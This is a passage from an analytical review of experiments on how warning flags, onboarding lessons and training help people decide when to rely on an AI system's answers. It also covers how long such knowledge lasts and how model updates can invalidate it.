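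The flagged cases are a more direct test. Accuracy differed significantly between conditions in only one of the six groups, the woodpeckers. There, people with the AI alone did worse than people without an AI, and people with flags did better than those with the AI alone. The flags therefore undid the harm from the AI's wrong answers, though hiding the AI's answer would presumably have worked about as well.

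Cabrera and colleagues attribute the mixed results to differences in what users could do with a warning. On satellite images, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, and those with the AI corrected its errors without a warning. On reviews, people who knew that the AI was probably wrong still couldn't tell a fake review from a genuine one. The woodpecker flag named the two birds to compare, and most people could tell them apart once they looked. The researchers recommend that a warning suggest both whether and how to override the AI.

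This explanation is plausible but doesn't quite fit the reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so someone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten flagged reviews would have got seven right without knowing anything about fake reviews. Participants evidently did not do this consistently. They may not have thought of it, or may have been reluctant to trust a percentage over their own reading. If the message had said that the opposite answer is right in four out of five such reviews, they would not have had to work this out themselves. The wren results don't fit the explanation well either, because that flag also named two birds and accuracy did not clearly improve. However, the AI was right on two of the five wrens, which left less room for improvement, and five cases per person is few.

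Participants also improved as they went along. On reviews, accuracy in the flag condition rose by 0.62 percentage points per case, or about 18 points from the first case to the last. People with and without flags started at similar levels, and those with flags gradually pulled ahead as they learned to use them. On birds, accuracy rose by 0.31 points per case, or about 9 points in all, and people with flags were ahead of those with the AI alone from the start. On satellite images, people with flags started higher than people working alone but finished level with them. The researchers treat these curves as exploratory because they had no prior hypothesis about them. The curves suggest that users may need practice before flags help them, and that they may also learn about the AI from each flag.

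Seeing the flags did not significantly change how helpful and trustworthy people rated the AI, or how likely they said they were to use it again.

### Warning only the users who overrely

A user who already checks flagged cases carefully doesn't need warnings about them. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, designed warnings that appear only when a user seems to be relying on an AI that is worse at the task than she is. If she was more likely than the AI to do a task correctly but chose the AI anyway, the software counted this as a sign of overreliance. It showed a warning when she did so at least twice in three tasks.

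Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, they could either let the drone inspect the road or inspect an image themselves. In good weather, the drone was right 90% of the time. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm cut this to 50%, while people inspecting images themselves were still right more than 80% of the time. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get one of four kinds of warning or none. The table shows the results for checkpoints 10 to 15, during the storm. d′ measures how well the person and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them, and 0 means no better than chance.

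| Warning | Inspections by hand | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Red triangle | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Falling tone | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Text | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without a warning, people kept using the drone through the storm, although they could hear the thunder and see the indicator drop. The constant display of reliability made little difference to them. The text warning, "This choice might not be a good idea", nearly tripled the share of inspections done by hand and significantly raised d′. It was the only warning that mentioned the user's choice, and Okamura and Yamada suggest that this made the next step clearer. The triangle was conspicuous, but people had to work out what it meant. This agrees with Cabrera and colleagues' view that a warning should point to an action.

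Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, which is the main weakness in the result. But the 12-point difference between the text group and the group without warnings is about what we would expect from how often each group inspected by hand. If inspections by hand are right about 88% of the time and the drone is right 50% of the time, then inspecting by hand 63% of the time gives an accuracy of 74%, and doing so 22% of the time gives 58%. The text warning probably improved accuracy, but the experiment was too small to confirm it. The analysis also excluded 78 of the 194 people who started, because they steered the drone off course. The remaining groups ranged from 18 to 29 people and may no longer have been fully comparable.

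The text warnings became rarer as people changed their behaviour. In the text group, 45% triggered one at the tenth checkpoint and 7% at the fifteenth. A system like this could show fewer warnings than one that flags every case in a region, which may limit alert fatigue. However, it needs an estimate of how well the user performs the task. Okamura and Yamada could assume this because they had designed the task, but a hospital would need data on each clinician's own errors. The warning also appeared just after the user had chosen the drone, so most of its effect must have come at later checkpoints, whereas a clinician would want it before signing the report.

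A later method, Pred-RC, estimates how likely the user is to rely on the AI with and without a warning, and uses these estimates to decide whether to show one. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes the method and notes that constantly monitoring reliability information can add to people's workload.

### Warnings in language model interfaces

The warning most users of language models know is a fixed notice that the model can make mistakes. It appears whatever the question, so it can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) ran a randomized trial and reached the conclusion in their title, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a general warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in it but did not make them less likely to be influenced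 by particular false statements. Both findings support the case for flags because they suggest that general doubt does not readily lead people to doubt a particular answer.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model's advice. In the study, 400 crowd workers answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice generated with GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the unmodified advice, and another saw it with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third group saw it with the words the model had given a low probability highlighted, in pink below about 61% and in red below about 37%. The last group saw the reasoning without its conclusion and had to work out the answer it supported.

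The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer. The ratio is the share who followed right advice divided by the share who followed wrong advice, so a ratio of 1 means they could not tell right advice from wrong.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With reminder | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
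| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without conclusion | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and removing the conclusion both made people reject significantly more wrong advice, but people also seemed to reject more right advice. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic questions (p = 0.04). That result is weak evidence against Kıyak and colleagues, because Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, and one p-value just below 0.05 among 12 could easily be chance. None of the three methods significantly improved final accuracy. On the logic questions, people also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones, so asking users how sure they are would be a poor way to decide who needs a warning.

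None of these methods is a flag in the sense used here. The reminder appeared on every answer, and the highlighting showed the model's confidence in individual words, which can be high even when the claim is false. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of that step. Bo and colleagues point out that it may reduce overreliance by itself and that many ordinary users would skip it. They also suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high, which would turn the reminder into a flag. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers deliberately supplied wrong advice half the time, so the results depend more on how people respond to advice than on the model.

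Flags are harder to build for a chatbot than for an image classifier. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion, which makes it hard to count errors and find the regions where they occur. It also argues that a model that can talk about anything may seem competent at everything, which hides its weaknesses in particular subjects. In a long conversation, the risky claim may come several turns before the user acts on it. Software might monitor how people use the answers, much as Okamura and Yamada's did. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that people who accepted more planted misinformation tended to skim answers and copy them whole, while more careful users copied selected parts and edited them. A flag could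 appear when someone copies a whole answer on a subject where the model is known to err, though copying is only a rough sign of overreliance, since the user may check the text after pasting it.

The form of the flag also matters. For a model that recommends cancer treatments, Marai and colleagues use a yellow thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon to show how much data supports each recommendation. Next to it, they show a second prediction based on similar patients. They also considered plain text warnings, which resembled the disclaimers that people already ignore, and more conspicuous markers, which obscured the prediction. They intend the icon to make clinicians pause and reflect, but report no measurements of whether it does.

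## Experiments that compared teaching, flags and both

One reason to combine teaching with flags is that a yellow icon beside a prediction means little to a clinician who has never learned what it stands for. A short lesson could tell her which patients the icon marks, how much more often the model errs on them, and what to do when it appears. Each icon she later sees would then remind her of the lesson when she needs it.

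Earlier experiments suggest that a lesson could help people use flags. It could have explained Okamura and Yamada's red triangle, and it might have given Cabrera and colleagues' participants some of the skill with flags that they gained only gradually on the hotel reviews. Flags could in turn correct misunderstandings of a lesson. Stringham and colleagues' participants wrongly applied a warning about calculations to questions on statistics and machine learning. Software that flagged only the questions the warning covered would have shown no flag on those.

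Flags and lessons usually come from the same list of failure regions. A user who has learned the list perfectly gains nothing from the flags and still has to read them. If she remembers a region differently from how the software defines it, she has to decide which to believe. Using both could therefore be better or worse than using one.

### Lessons and recommendations on traffic lights

Mozannar and colleagues seem to have run the only experiment that compares lessons alone, advice during the task alone, and the two together against a group that had neither. They tested four groups of 50 crowd workers on the traffic-light task, and each worker judged 20 images in each condition. The first group worked alone and with the detector, in random order. The second took the ten lessons, then worked with and without recommendations on the dashboard, also in random order. The third took shorter lessons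 that gave feedback on their attempts but had no descriptions or galleries, and that used regions picked by a different algorithm. The fourth had no lessons but saw the recommendations.

In the table, the figure after ± is the standard error, which measures how much an average would typically vary from one sample to another. The p-values, corrected for multiple comparisons, compare each row with people who had the detector but neither lessons nor recommendations. The fourth column shows how often people pressed the button to adopt the detector's answer.

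| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Adjusted p | Adopted AI's answer | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 79.0 ± 0.7 | 0.272 | – | – |
| Person alone | 78.5 ± 1.7 | 0.455 | – | 5.4 |
| Person with detector | 77.2 ± 1.4 | – | 16.5% | 7.8 |
| Short lessons | 80.4 ± 1.4 | 0.261 | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| Full lessons | 82.6 ± 1.3 | 0.042 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| Recommendations | 81.4 ± 1.8 | 0.206 | 21.4% | 8.7 |
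| Full lessons and recommendations | 79.9 ± 1.4 | 0.268 | 66.5% | 7.6 |

Only the full lessons raised accuracy significantly. The gain was 5.4 points, although the paper's introduction gives it as 5.2. The standard error is about 1.9, so the true gain could plausibly be from about 2 to 9 points.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that onboarding "on its own is sufficient" and that the recommendations, in their current form, are not an effective strategy. But they tested each condition only against the group that had neither. A significant gain from lessons and a non-significant gain from recommendations do not show that lessons are better than recommendations. The difference between those two conditions is 82.6 − 81.4 = 1.2 points. Since different people took part in each, its standard error is

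√(1.3² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.2

The data are compatible with anything from an advantage of about 3 points for recommendations to an advantage of about 6 points for lessons. With this much variation between people, a study would need roughly 215 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points.

The same problem affects the short lessons. The researchers argue that because these did not raise accuracy significantly, the full lessons must have done more than make people familiar with the task. That is possible, but the data don't establish it, because the full lessons raised accuracy by 2.2 points more than the short ones, with a standard error of 1.9. More than half of the 5.4-point gain from the full lessons may have come from trying images and getting feedback.

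The difference in speed is much clearer. People who had taken the full lessons were 2.8 seconds faster per image than people who saw only recommendations, with a standard error of 0.6. If the lessons take half an hour, people make up that time after about 650 images. But the taught group had also had more practice by the time of the test, so we can't attribute the whole difference to what they knew about the detector.

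### Why using both may have done worse

The same people were 2.7 points less accurate with both lessons and recommendations than with lessons alone. The paper reports no test of this difference, and its figures are not enough to calculate one. The standard error would be about 1.9 if people's scores in the two conditions were unrelated, and the difference could then easily be chance. It would be smaller if people who did well in one condition also tended to do well in the other, in which case the loss might be real.

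The gains from lessons and recommendations were not additive. Lessons alone raised accuracy by 5.4 points and recommendations alone by 4.2, so people given both would have reached 86.8% if the two gains had simply summed. They reached 79.9%. The standard error of this 6.9-point shortfall is at most about 3, unless people's scores in the two taught conditions were negatively correlated. Some shortfall was likely because the lessons and recommendations came from the same ten regions. But if the recommendations had only repeated what people already knew, accuracy should have stayed near the 82.6% reached with lessons alone.

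People who had both lessons and recommendations pressed the button to adopt the detector's answer on 66.5% of images. The same people did so on 25.5% of images when they saw no recommendations, and people who saw recommendations without lessons did so on 21.4%. The published paper and a longer version both report the 66.5% figure, but neither explains it.

Learning where the recommendations came from may have led people to take them seriously, which is the intended effect of combining teaching with flags, while untaught people largely ignored them. But many of the recommendations were to rely on the detector, so taught people who followed them may have given up their own judgement on images where it would have helped. Their accuracy was 79.9%, close to the detector's own 79.0%. This explanation is speculative because the researchers do not report how often people followed each kind of recommendation.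 An error in recording the button presses could also have produced the 79.9% figure.

If the explanation is right, we can learn little about flags from the result, because flags never advise users to accept the AI's answer. Combining lessons with only flags would not have pushed people towards the detector in this way, although it might have made them too suspicious.

The conditions also overlapped. Everyone had read the introductory card with the detector's accuracy on several subgroups, so even the comparison group had some teaching, and people given only recommendations had a light version of the combined condition. The card that Mozannar and colleagues used also put the accuracy of people alone at 72%. In the experiment it was 78.5%, about the same as the detector's, so the card probably made users underrate their own judgement. Because the order was random, about half of the people in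 the second group had already worked with recommendations when they did the images without them, and may have learned something from the recommendations.

After the test, the researchers asked people how they had decided when to rely on the detector, and used GPT-4 to summarize the replies. People who had been taught more often mentioned using the detector when they were unsure, particularly when visibility was poor or objects were far away, and considering features such as the type of road. This analysis, which the researchers call informal, suggests that some people turned the lessons into a general rule to use the detector when they can't see well, instead of trying to remember ten regions. Such a rule may be easier to keep in mind, but a recommendation about a particular region can contradict it.

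### Lessons and recommendations on multiple-choice questions

The second task used questions from MMLU and answers from GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers chose 14 subjects, including five on which the model was significantly better than its average and five on which it was significantly worse, so knowing its weak subjects should have been useful. People answered 15 questions per condition. The researchers left out the short lessons to save money.

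| Condition | Accuracy (%) | Adjusted p | Adopted AI's answer | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo alone | 72.9 ± 0.6 | 0.230 | – | – |
| Person alone | 52.8 ± 2.2 | below 0.001 | – | 30.6 |
| Person with AI | 75.0 ± 1.7 | – | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| Lessons | 74.4 ± 1.7 | 0.792 | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| Recommendations | 69.8 ± 1.8 | 0.101 | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| Lessons and recommendations | 73.7 ± 1.8 | 0.747 | 34.5% | 22.9 |

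No intervention improved accuracy over simply giving people the AI. Recommendations on their own lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, which the researchers call weakly significant, though the adjusted p-value is 0.101. Accuracy was 4.6 points higher with lessons than with recommendations, with a standard error of about 2.5. This is better evidence for teaching than the traffic-light result, but the plausible range still runs from no difference to about 9 points.

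Advice to ignore the AI is risky on this task because people working alone were right only 53% of the time. On a sample screen in the paper, the dashboard shows a recommendation to ignore the AI's answer to a question about which trait a child might inherit from his father. The AI's answer, a gap between the teeth, is correct and comes with an explanation. The region described in the recommendation mixes algebra, biology, public relations and statistics. Users who follow the recommendation have to find the answer themselves. Some seem to have tried, since people given only recommendations took about six seconds longer per question than people given neither teaching nor recommendations.

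The drop in button presses is too small to explain the loss by itself. Recommendations reduced the share of answers adopted with the button by 5.8 points. If people had replaced those answers with their own, at 53% accuracy instead of 73%, overall accuracy would have fallen by only about 1.2 points. But people could also agree with the AI by choosing the same option without pressing the button, so the recommendations may have turned them away from the AI's answers more than the drop in presses suggests.

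People who got both lessons and recommendations pressed the button about as rarely as people who got only recommendations, but they were 3.9 points more accurate. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, the lessons may have taught people which recommendations to disregard, which would be an advantage of combining the two.

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons why lessons did not help here. The AI, GPT-3.5-turbo, was far more accurate than the users, and it gave a one-sentence explanation with every answer. Some explanations included a statement that the question could not be answered from the information given, which warned users without a lesson or flag. GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, but the first reason may matter more now. As models become more accurate relative to their users, there are fewer regions where users should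 replace the model's answer with their own, whether a lesson or a flag identifies those regions.

### What an immediate test leaves out

People took these tests soon after their lessons, before they had much time to forget. That favours teaching and gives flags little chance to remind people of what they learned. To show how much this could matter, an invented example uses the region with 20 errors from the first section and a user who corrects four in five of the errors she is alerted to. Flags alert her to 64% of the 20 errors, however long ago the lesson was. Her memory of the lesson alerts her to 90% straight afterwards and 30% some months later. If memory and flags fail independently, she corrects the following numbers of errors.

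| | Lesson | Flags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the lesson | 14.4 | 10.2 | 15.4 |
| Months later | 4.8 | 10.2 | 12.0 |

On the first day, adding flags to the lesson helps her correct only one more error, a difference too small for an experiment of this size to detect. Months later, it helps her correct seven more. The developer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether flags are worth adding, depending on when the experiment took place. The example leaves out alert fatigue, which would also lower the figures for flags over time, and the possibility that flags reinforce her memory, which would raise the figure for the lesson and flags combined.

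### Drivers with a brochure or a tutor

Driving studies provide indirect evidence, since drivers had to judge when a car's automation would fail, not whether an answer was right. In *Should I take over?*, Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2019) showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car in city traffic and asked them to press a button when they thought the car could no longer cope. To test teaching, the researchers gave one group information about what the car could and couldn't do and gave the other group none. The information did not appear to help people decide, though a study this small could have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers concluded that owner's manuals might not be enough and that drivers may need support in the car that suits the situation.

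Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020) built a digital in-car tutor and compared it with a brochure in a driving simulator, in *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*. One group of 19 people read the brochure for ten minutes before driving. Another 19 got the same information about the car from the tutor while they drove, through a recorded voice and images on the windscreen. The tutor explained one of the car's systems on an empty stretch of road. As the driver approached a situation that the system might or might not handle, the tutor gave a reminder of the relevant capabilities and limits. Afterwards it gave feedback on what the driver had done.

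The tutor's reminders resemble flags because they appeared when a known limit was relevant and left the decision to the driver. However, the tutor never told drivers to switch the automation off, and the researchers say they do not intend it as a warning system. The comparison is therefore closer to one between teaching with reminders and teaching in advance than to one between flags and teaching.

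Drivers had to leave the automation on when it was safe and switch it off when it was not. The first session had ten driving scenarios, half of them unsafe for the automation. The second session followed after a ten-minute break and the third after two weeks. Each had eight scenarios and no tutor. Only 11 people from each group came back for the third. The percentages below come from the paper's counts for each scenario, as does the d′ in the last column, which measures how well drivers told safe scenarios from unsafe ones.

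| Session | Group | Left on when unsafe | Switched off when safe | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, tutor active | Brochure | 28% | 39% | 0.8 |
| | Tutor | 14% | 35% | 1.5 |
| Second, no tutor | Brochure | 17% | 25% | 1.6 |
| | Tutor | 11% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Third, no tutor | Brochure | 14% | 16% | 2.1 |
| | Tutor | 5% | 34% | 2.1 |

With the tutor active, drivers left the automation on in half as many unsafe scenarios. The largest differences came when a bus hid a pedestrian (3 errors versus 12) and when lane markings disappeared before a sharp bend (2 versus 10). In both scenarios, the tutor group also took back control earlier. But in fog, six people in the tutor group left the automation on too long, compared with two in the brochure group, although the tutor had reminded them that the car has trouble in bad weather.

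The overall advantage in the first session is fairly weak statistically. A simple test found significantly fewer errors in the tutor group, but an analysis that allowed for differences between drivers and scenarios gave a p-value of 0.050. The groups did not differ significantly in total errors in either later session. (The counts themselves are slightly inconsistent. For the second session, the text gives 16 and 12 cases of unsafe reliance, while the scenario counts add up to 13 and 8.)

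By the third session, the two groups could tell safe scenarios from unsafe ones equally well (as measured by d′), but the tutor group was more cautious, switching the automation off in 34% of the safe scenarios, against 16% for the brochure group (p = 0.049). Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that the tutor's repeated reminders of the car's limits led drivers to take over at a lower level of doubt. The equal d′ values fit this explanation well, though they come from 22 people. An unnecessary takeover in a car does little harm, but a clinician who was as cautious with a classifier that is usually right could replace many correct answers with wrong ones.

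The brochure group may have caught up because its drivers also got feedback. If they left the automation on in a situation it couldn't handle, the car crashed and the scenario ended. Few AI users get such quick and clear feedback, so people who only read about an AI's limits might not catch up as quickly. Everyone in the brochure group also read the brochure, whereas many drivers never open the manual. The tutor gave both reminders and follow-up feedback, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

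### More recent experiments

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 with both a taught group and a flagged group, though it may have missed one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* sorts earlier studies by the kind of cue users had. In some, the cue was in the AI's output, such as an explanation or a note that data were missing. In others, the cue was about a category of tasks, such as training before work beyond the AI's abilities. Comparing the two kinds of cue requires a study that includes both.

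*MUSE* (2026) compares interfaces for working with an AI agent on data science. Participants succeeded 90% of the time when the interface warned them about the agent's possible mistakes and 50% of the time when it did not. When they could also repair a problem on the spot, they resolved 2.8 warnings on average instead of 0.8, but their success rate stayed at 90%. They acted most consistently on warnings about method, such as testing a model on a single split of the data, and left more warnings unresolved when these required knowledge of the subject. Teaching users beforehand might help with the second kind, because they need that knowledge to judge whether the warning is right.

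*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) suggests that people may need some support before they heed warnings. The evidence is indirect because the tool alerted clinicians to possible errors of their own, not the AI's. At the start of an induction period, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as in the group without it, so they evidently saw or acted on the alerts only some of the time. Overall, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers stress the importance of user testing and active deployment. Practice with the alerts may also have helped, but the study's comparison can't separate the effect of practice from the effect of those measures.

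## How long knowledge of an AI's errors lasts

A lesson about an AI's errors can lose its value in three ways. The user may forget it, she may stop taking it seriously because the cases where the AI fails rarely come up in her work, or the developer may update the AI so that the lesson is no longer true. These problems need different remedies, because repeating a lesson helps against forgetting but strengthens a false belief if an update has made the lesson wrong.

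### Delayed tests of teaching about AI

No published study seems to have checked whether the gains from onboarding about an AI's failure regions last. Mozannar et al. and Stringham et al. both measured gains soon after the lessons. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) notes that most experiments on AI-assisted decisions last a single session, so they can't show whether an effect persists.

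The evidence on AI literacy courses, which teach how AI works and fails in general, is only slightly better. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, note that courses for educators usually end with an evaluation based on the educators' self-reports. Their study collected 18 months of records from chatbots that 87 educators built during a course. The records show how the educators used their knowledge, but not how much of it they retained. Of the 187 sets of instructions the educators wrote, 71% mentioned at least one limit on what the chatbot should do, but fewer than 10% addressed the risk that it would make things up. The educators evidently did not use some of what they were taught, even during the course.

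A limited search found only one delayed test of AI literacy, with a delay of two days. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils aged about 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who had not. All the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28%. Their final answers scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

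The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start, and 27 pupils who attended missed the test. Two days is also too short a time to learn much about forgetting, and Clerc and colleagues don't claim that the learning lasts. Their workshop taught a general habit of checking, which may be easier to keep than a list of regions.

### Two longer tests with AI-made images

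Researchers have run longer tests of a related kind of teaching, in which people learn the typical errors in AI-generated images. They judge whether a picture is real rather than whether an AI's advice is correct, but they too have to remember descriptions of errors and recognize them in new cases without a reminder.

In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) randomly assigned American adults to one of five short lessons or to no lesson, and analysed results from 1,112 of them. Two of the lessons worked straight away. One was a written description of common errors in AI-made images, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, and the other added an example image for each error. Two weeks later, 764 participants judged a new set of images. The table shows how many of the AI-made images they identified.

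| Lesson | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 63.5% |
| Text | 68.8% | 68.1% |
| Text and example images | 74.3% | 68.4% |

After two weeks, the advantage of the illustrated lesson over no lesson had fallen from 13.0 points to 4.9, and that of the text lesson from 7.5 to 4.5. Neither remaining advantage was statistically significant, but people may still have remembered some of what they had learned. If scores varied as much as in the first session, the true advantage of the illustrated lesson after two weeks could be anywhere from about 0 to 10 points. The illustrated lesson beat the text lesson by 5.5 points on the first day but by only 0.4 two weeks later, so a developer who chose between them using only an immediate test could easily overestimate the lasting difference.

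A game, an explanation of how image generators work, and ten practice images with feedback produced no significant gain even at first. People who got feedback without descriptions identified 60.0% of the AI-made images, slightly fewer than people who had no lesson. This is a little surprising, since the traffic-light study suggested that attempts and feedback might matter more than descriptions.

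Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, report much better retention. They used a short video and practice questions with explained answers to teach 524 people to recognize AI-made faces, and tested each person on faces from one of five image generators. Five months later, 342 of them took the test again without seeing the lesson again. Across 20 combinations of generator, lesson type and question type, the average change in score ranged from a loss of 7.3 points to a gain of 6.4, and none of the losses was significant.

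Several features of the study make this result less reassuring. The retest reused the images from the test given straight after the lesson. Results were similar on a set of new images, but the researchers had not matched it for difficulty. They had no untaught group, so improvement from general experience with AI-made images could have hidden some forgetting. About a third of the participants did not return, and each comparison rests on roughly 34 people, too few to rule out a moderate loss. The lesson followed by the 7.3-point loss had originally raised scores by about 12 points, so if the loss was real, people lost more than half of what they had gained.

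Still, practice may explain part of the large difference between the two studies. Guo and colleagues' participants received explanations and practiced, while the people who took Geissler and colleagues' two effective lessons only read. If practice makes lessons last, the traffic-light lessons might last fairly well, but nobody has checked.

### Limits that users rarely meet

Users may stop acting on a lesson they still remember if nothing in their work confirms it. The best evidence comes from driving. In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) had 51 people drive the same 56-kilometre motorway route in a simulator three times within six weeks. They all used the same adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead but can't handle every situation. One group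 read a correct description of the system, another read a description that left out its problems, and the third read a description that included problems that never occurred.

With experience, all three groups came to understand the system much as the correctly informed group did. Problems that drivers had read about but never encountered tended to drop out of their understanding of it. This helped when the problems were invented, but a driver can't distinguish an invented problem from a real one she hasn't encountered yet, so she may discard both.

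Warnings about AI failure regions are especially easy to discard, because the AI is often right inside those regions. In the worked example from the first section, it is right on 80% of the cases in the region. A clinician who learns the true diagnosis for five of these cases has about a one in three chance of seeing no error (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), in which case she may conclude that the warning was exaggerated. If the region makes up one case in 1,000 and she reads 50 images a day, she sees a case from it about once every 20 working days and an AI error there about once every 100.

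The comparison with driving is limited because drivers quickly find out whether the car handled a situation, while a clinician may never learn whether the classifier was right. Without that feedback, she gets no clear evidence against what she was taught about blurred images. She may still lose confidence in it if the classifier's answers on those images look as plausible as its other answers.

People also lose skills they have no reason to doubt when they stop using them. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined results from 53 articles on trained skills that people had stopped practising. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores followed a normal distribution, roughly 92% of people had scored above this later average straight after training. Performance fell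 more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, which is a bad sign for teaching, since matching a case to a region is purely cognitive.

We can't apply that figure directly to an AI's users. They work with the AI every day, so they keep practising most of the task, and only their knowledge of the rare regions goes unused. On the other hand, many of the skills in such studies take far longer to learn than a half-hour lesson, and people tend to keep what they have practised thoroughly. The finding supports the claim that unused knowledge fades, but it is little help in estimating how fast users would forget.

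### What phishing training suggests

Phishing messages trick people into revealing passwords or other information. Employers teach staff to recognize them, and researchers have followed the results for much longer than in any study of AI onboarding. Spotting phishing has something in common with catching an AI's errors, since an employee has to notice an occasional bad message among many good ones, using signs she learned earlier, while busy with something else.

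In *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020) studied a training programme in a German public administration with 409 employees. Employees distinguished phishing from legitimate emails significantly better straight after the programme and four months later. After six months, they no longer did significantly better than before the programme. The researchers recommend a reminder after six months.

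Results from actual behaviour at work are less encouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomized experiment in which more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organization received ten rounds of simulated phishing emails. Whether employees fell for the emails was not significantly related to how recently they had completed their annual security training.

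The two findings may be compatible. Someone taking a phishing test knows that some of the emails are fraudulent and looks for the signs, but at work she also has to think to look. A delayed test of AI onboarding could therefore overstate its lasting effect if it asked users to name the AI's weak areas. It would be better to give users ordinary cases and see whether they handle the risky ones differently.

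Phishing researchers have also tried teaching people right after they make a mistake. Someone who clicks on a link in a simulated phishing email sees a page that explains how they could have recognized it. In *School of Phish*, Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues (2009) tested this with 515 people at a university. After 28 days, people who got the lesson were still less likely to give information to fake websites, and a second lesson during the study reduced the risk further. The training didn't make people less willing to click on links in legitimate emails, so they had learned to tell phishing emails from legitimate ones.

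Ho and colleagues tested the same idea on a much larger scale and found almost no benefit. Across the lessons, trained employees failed only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most employees spent very little time on the page. The later study is stronger evidence about ordinary workplaces because it was larger and the employees hadn't volunteered for a study of training. It suggests that a well-timed lesson achieves little if people close it to get back to work.

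Teaching at the moment of a mistake would be harder with AI errors. An employer knows that a simulated email is fake because the employer sent it, but when a clinician accepts the classifier's answer on a blurred image, it may be weeks before anyone knows whether the answer was wrong. A developer could avoid this problem by using old cases with known diagnoses in a practice session, but then the lesson would no longer come at the moment of a real mistake.

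Another difference favours teaching about AI. Attackers change their messages to get past people who have learned the usual signs of phishing, while a classifier that does badly on blurred images will keep doing so until somebody changes it. A failure region can also be much narrower than phishing, which takes many forms. A user might remember one clear description longer than an employee remembers a dozen signs of fraud, though no study has compared the two.

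### When an update makes the lesson false

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and the people who work with it less so. People learn from experience when to trust the AI. If the new version errs on cases that the old one got right, they go on trusting it there. The researchers measured how well an update fits what users have learned. Let R₁ be the set of cases that the old version gets right and R₂ the set that the new version gets right. Then:

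compatibility = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁|

A value of 1 means that the new version introduces no new errors. In tests on three kinds of high-stakes prediction, standard training methods did not produce compatible updates. The researchers proposed training the new version to minimize L + λD, where L is the usual measure of error, D measures error only on the cases the old version got right, and λ sets how much new errors count. A larger λ makes the new version more compatible but may make it less accurate.

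In the worked example, the old version got 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, 20 of them among the 100 cases in the region. Suppose a taught user corrects 60% of the errors in the region and spoils 5% of the right answers there. She corrects 12 and spoils 4, leaving 42 errors. An update then fixes all 20 errors in the region but introduces 10 elsewhere, so the AI alone makes 40. The user is still suspicious of the region, where she now has no errors to correct and spoils 5 of the 100 right answers, raising the final number of errors to 45.

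This update has a compatibility of 940/950, or 99%. The score is high partly because it counts only new errors, which hurt users who trust the AI too much. It leaves out the harm from outdated distrust, which matters more for people who have learned a list of weaknesses. If the update had introduced no new errors, its compatibility would have been 1, but the user would still have spoiled five right answers.

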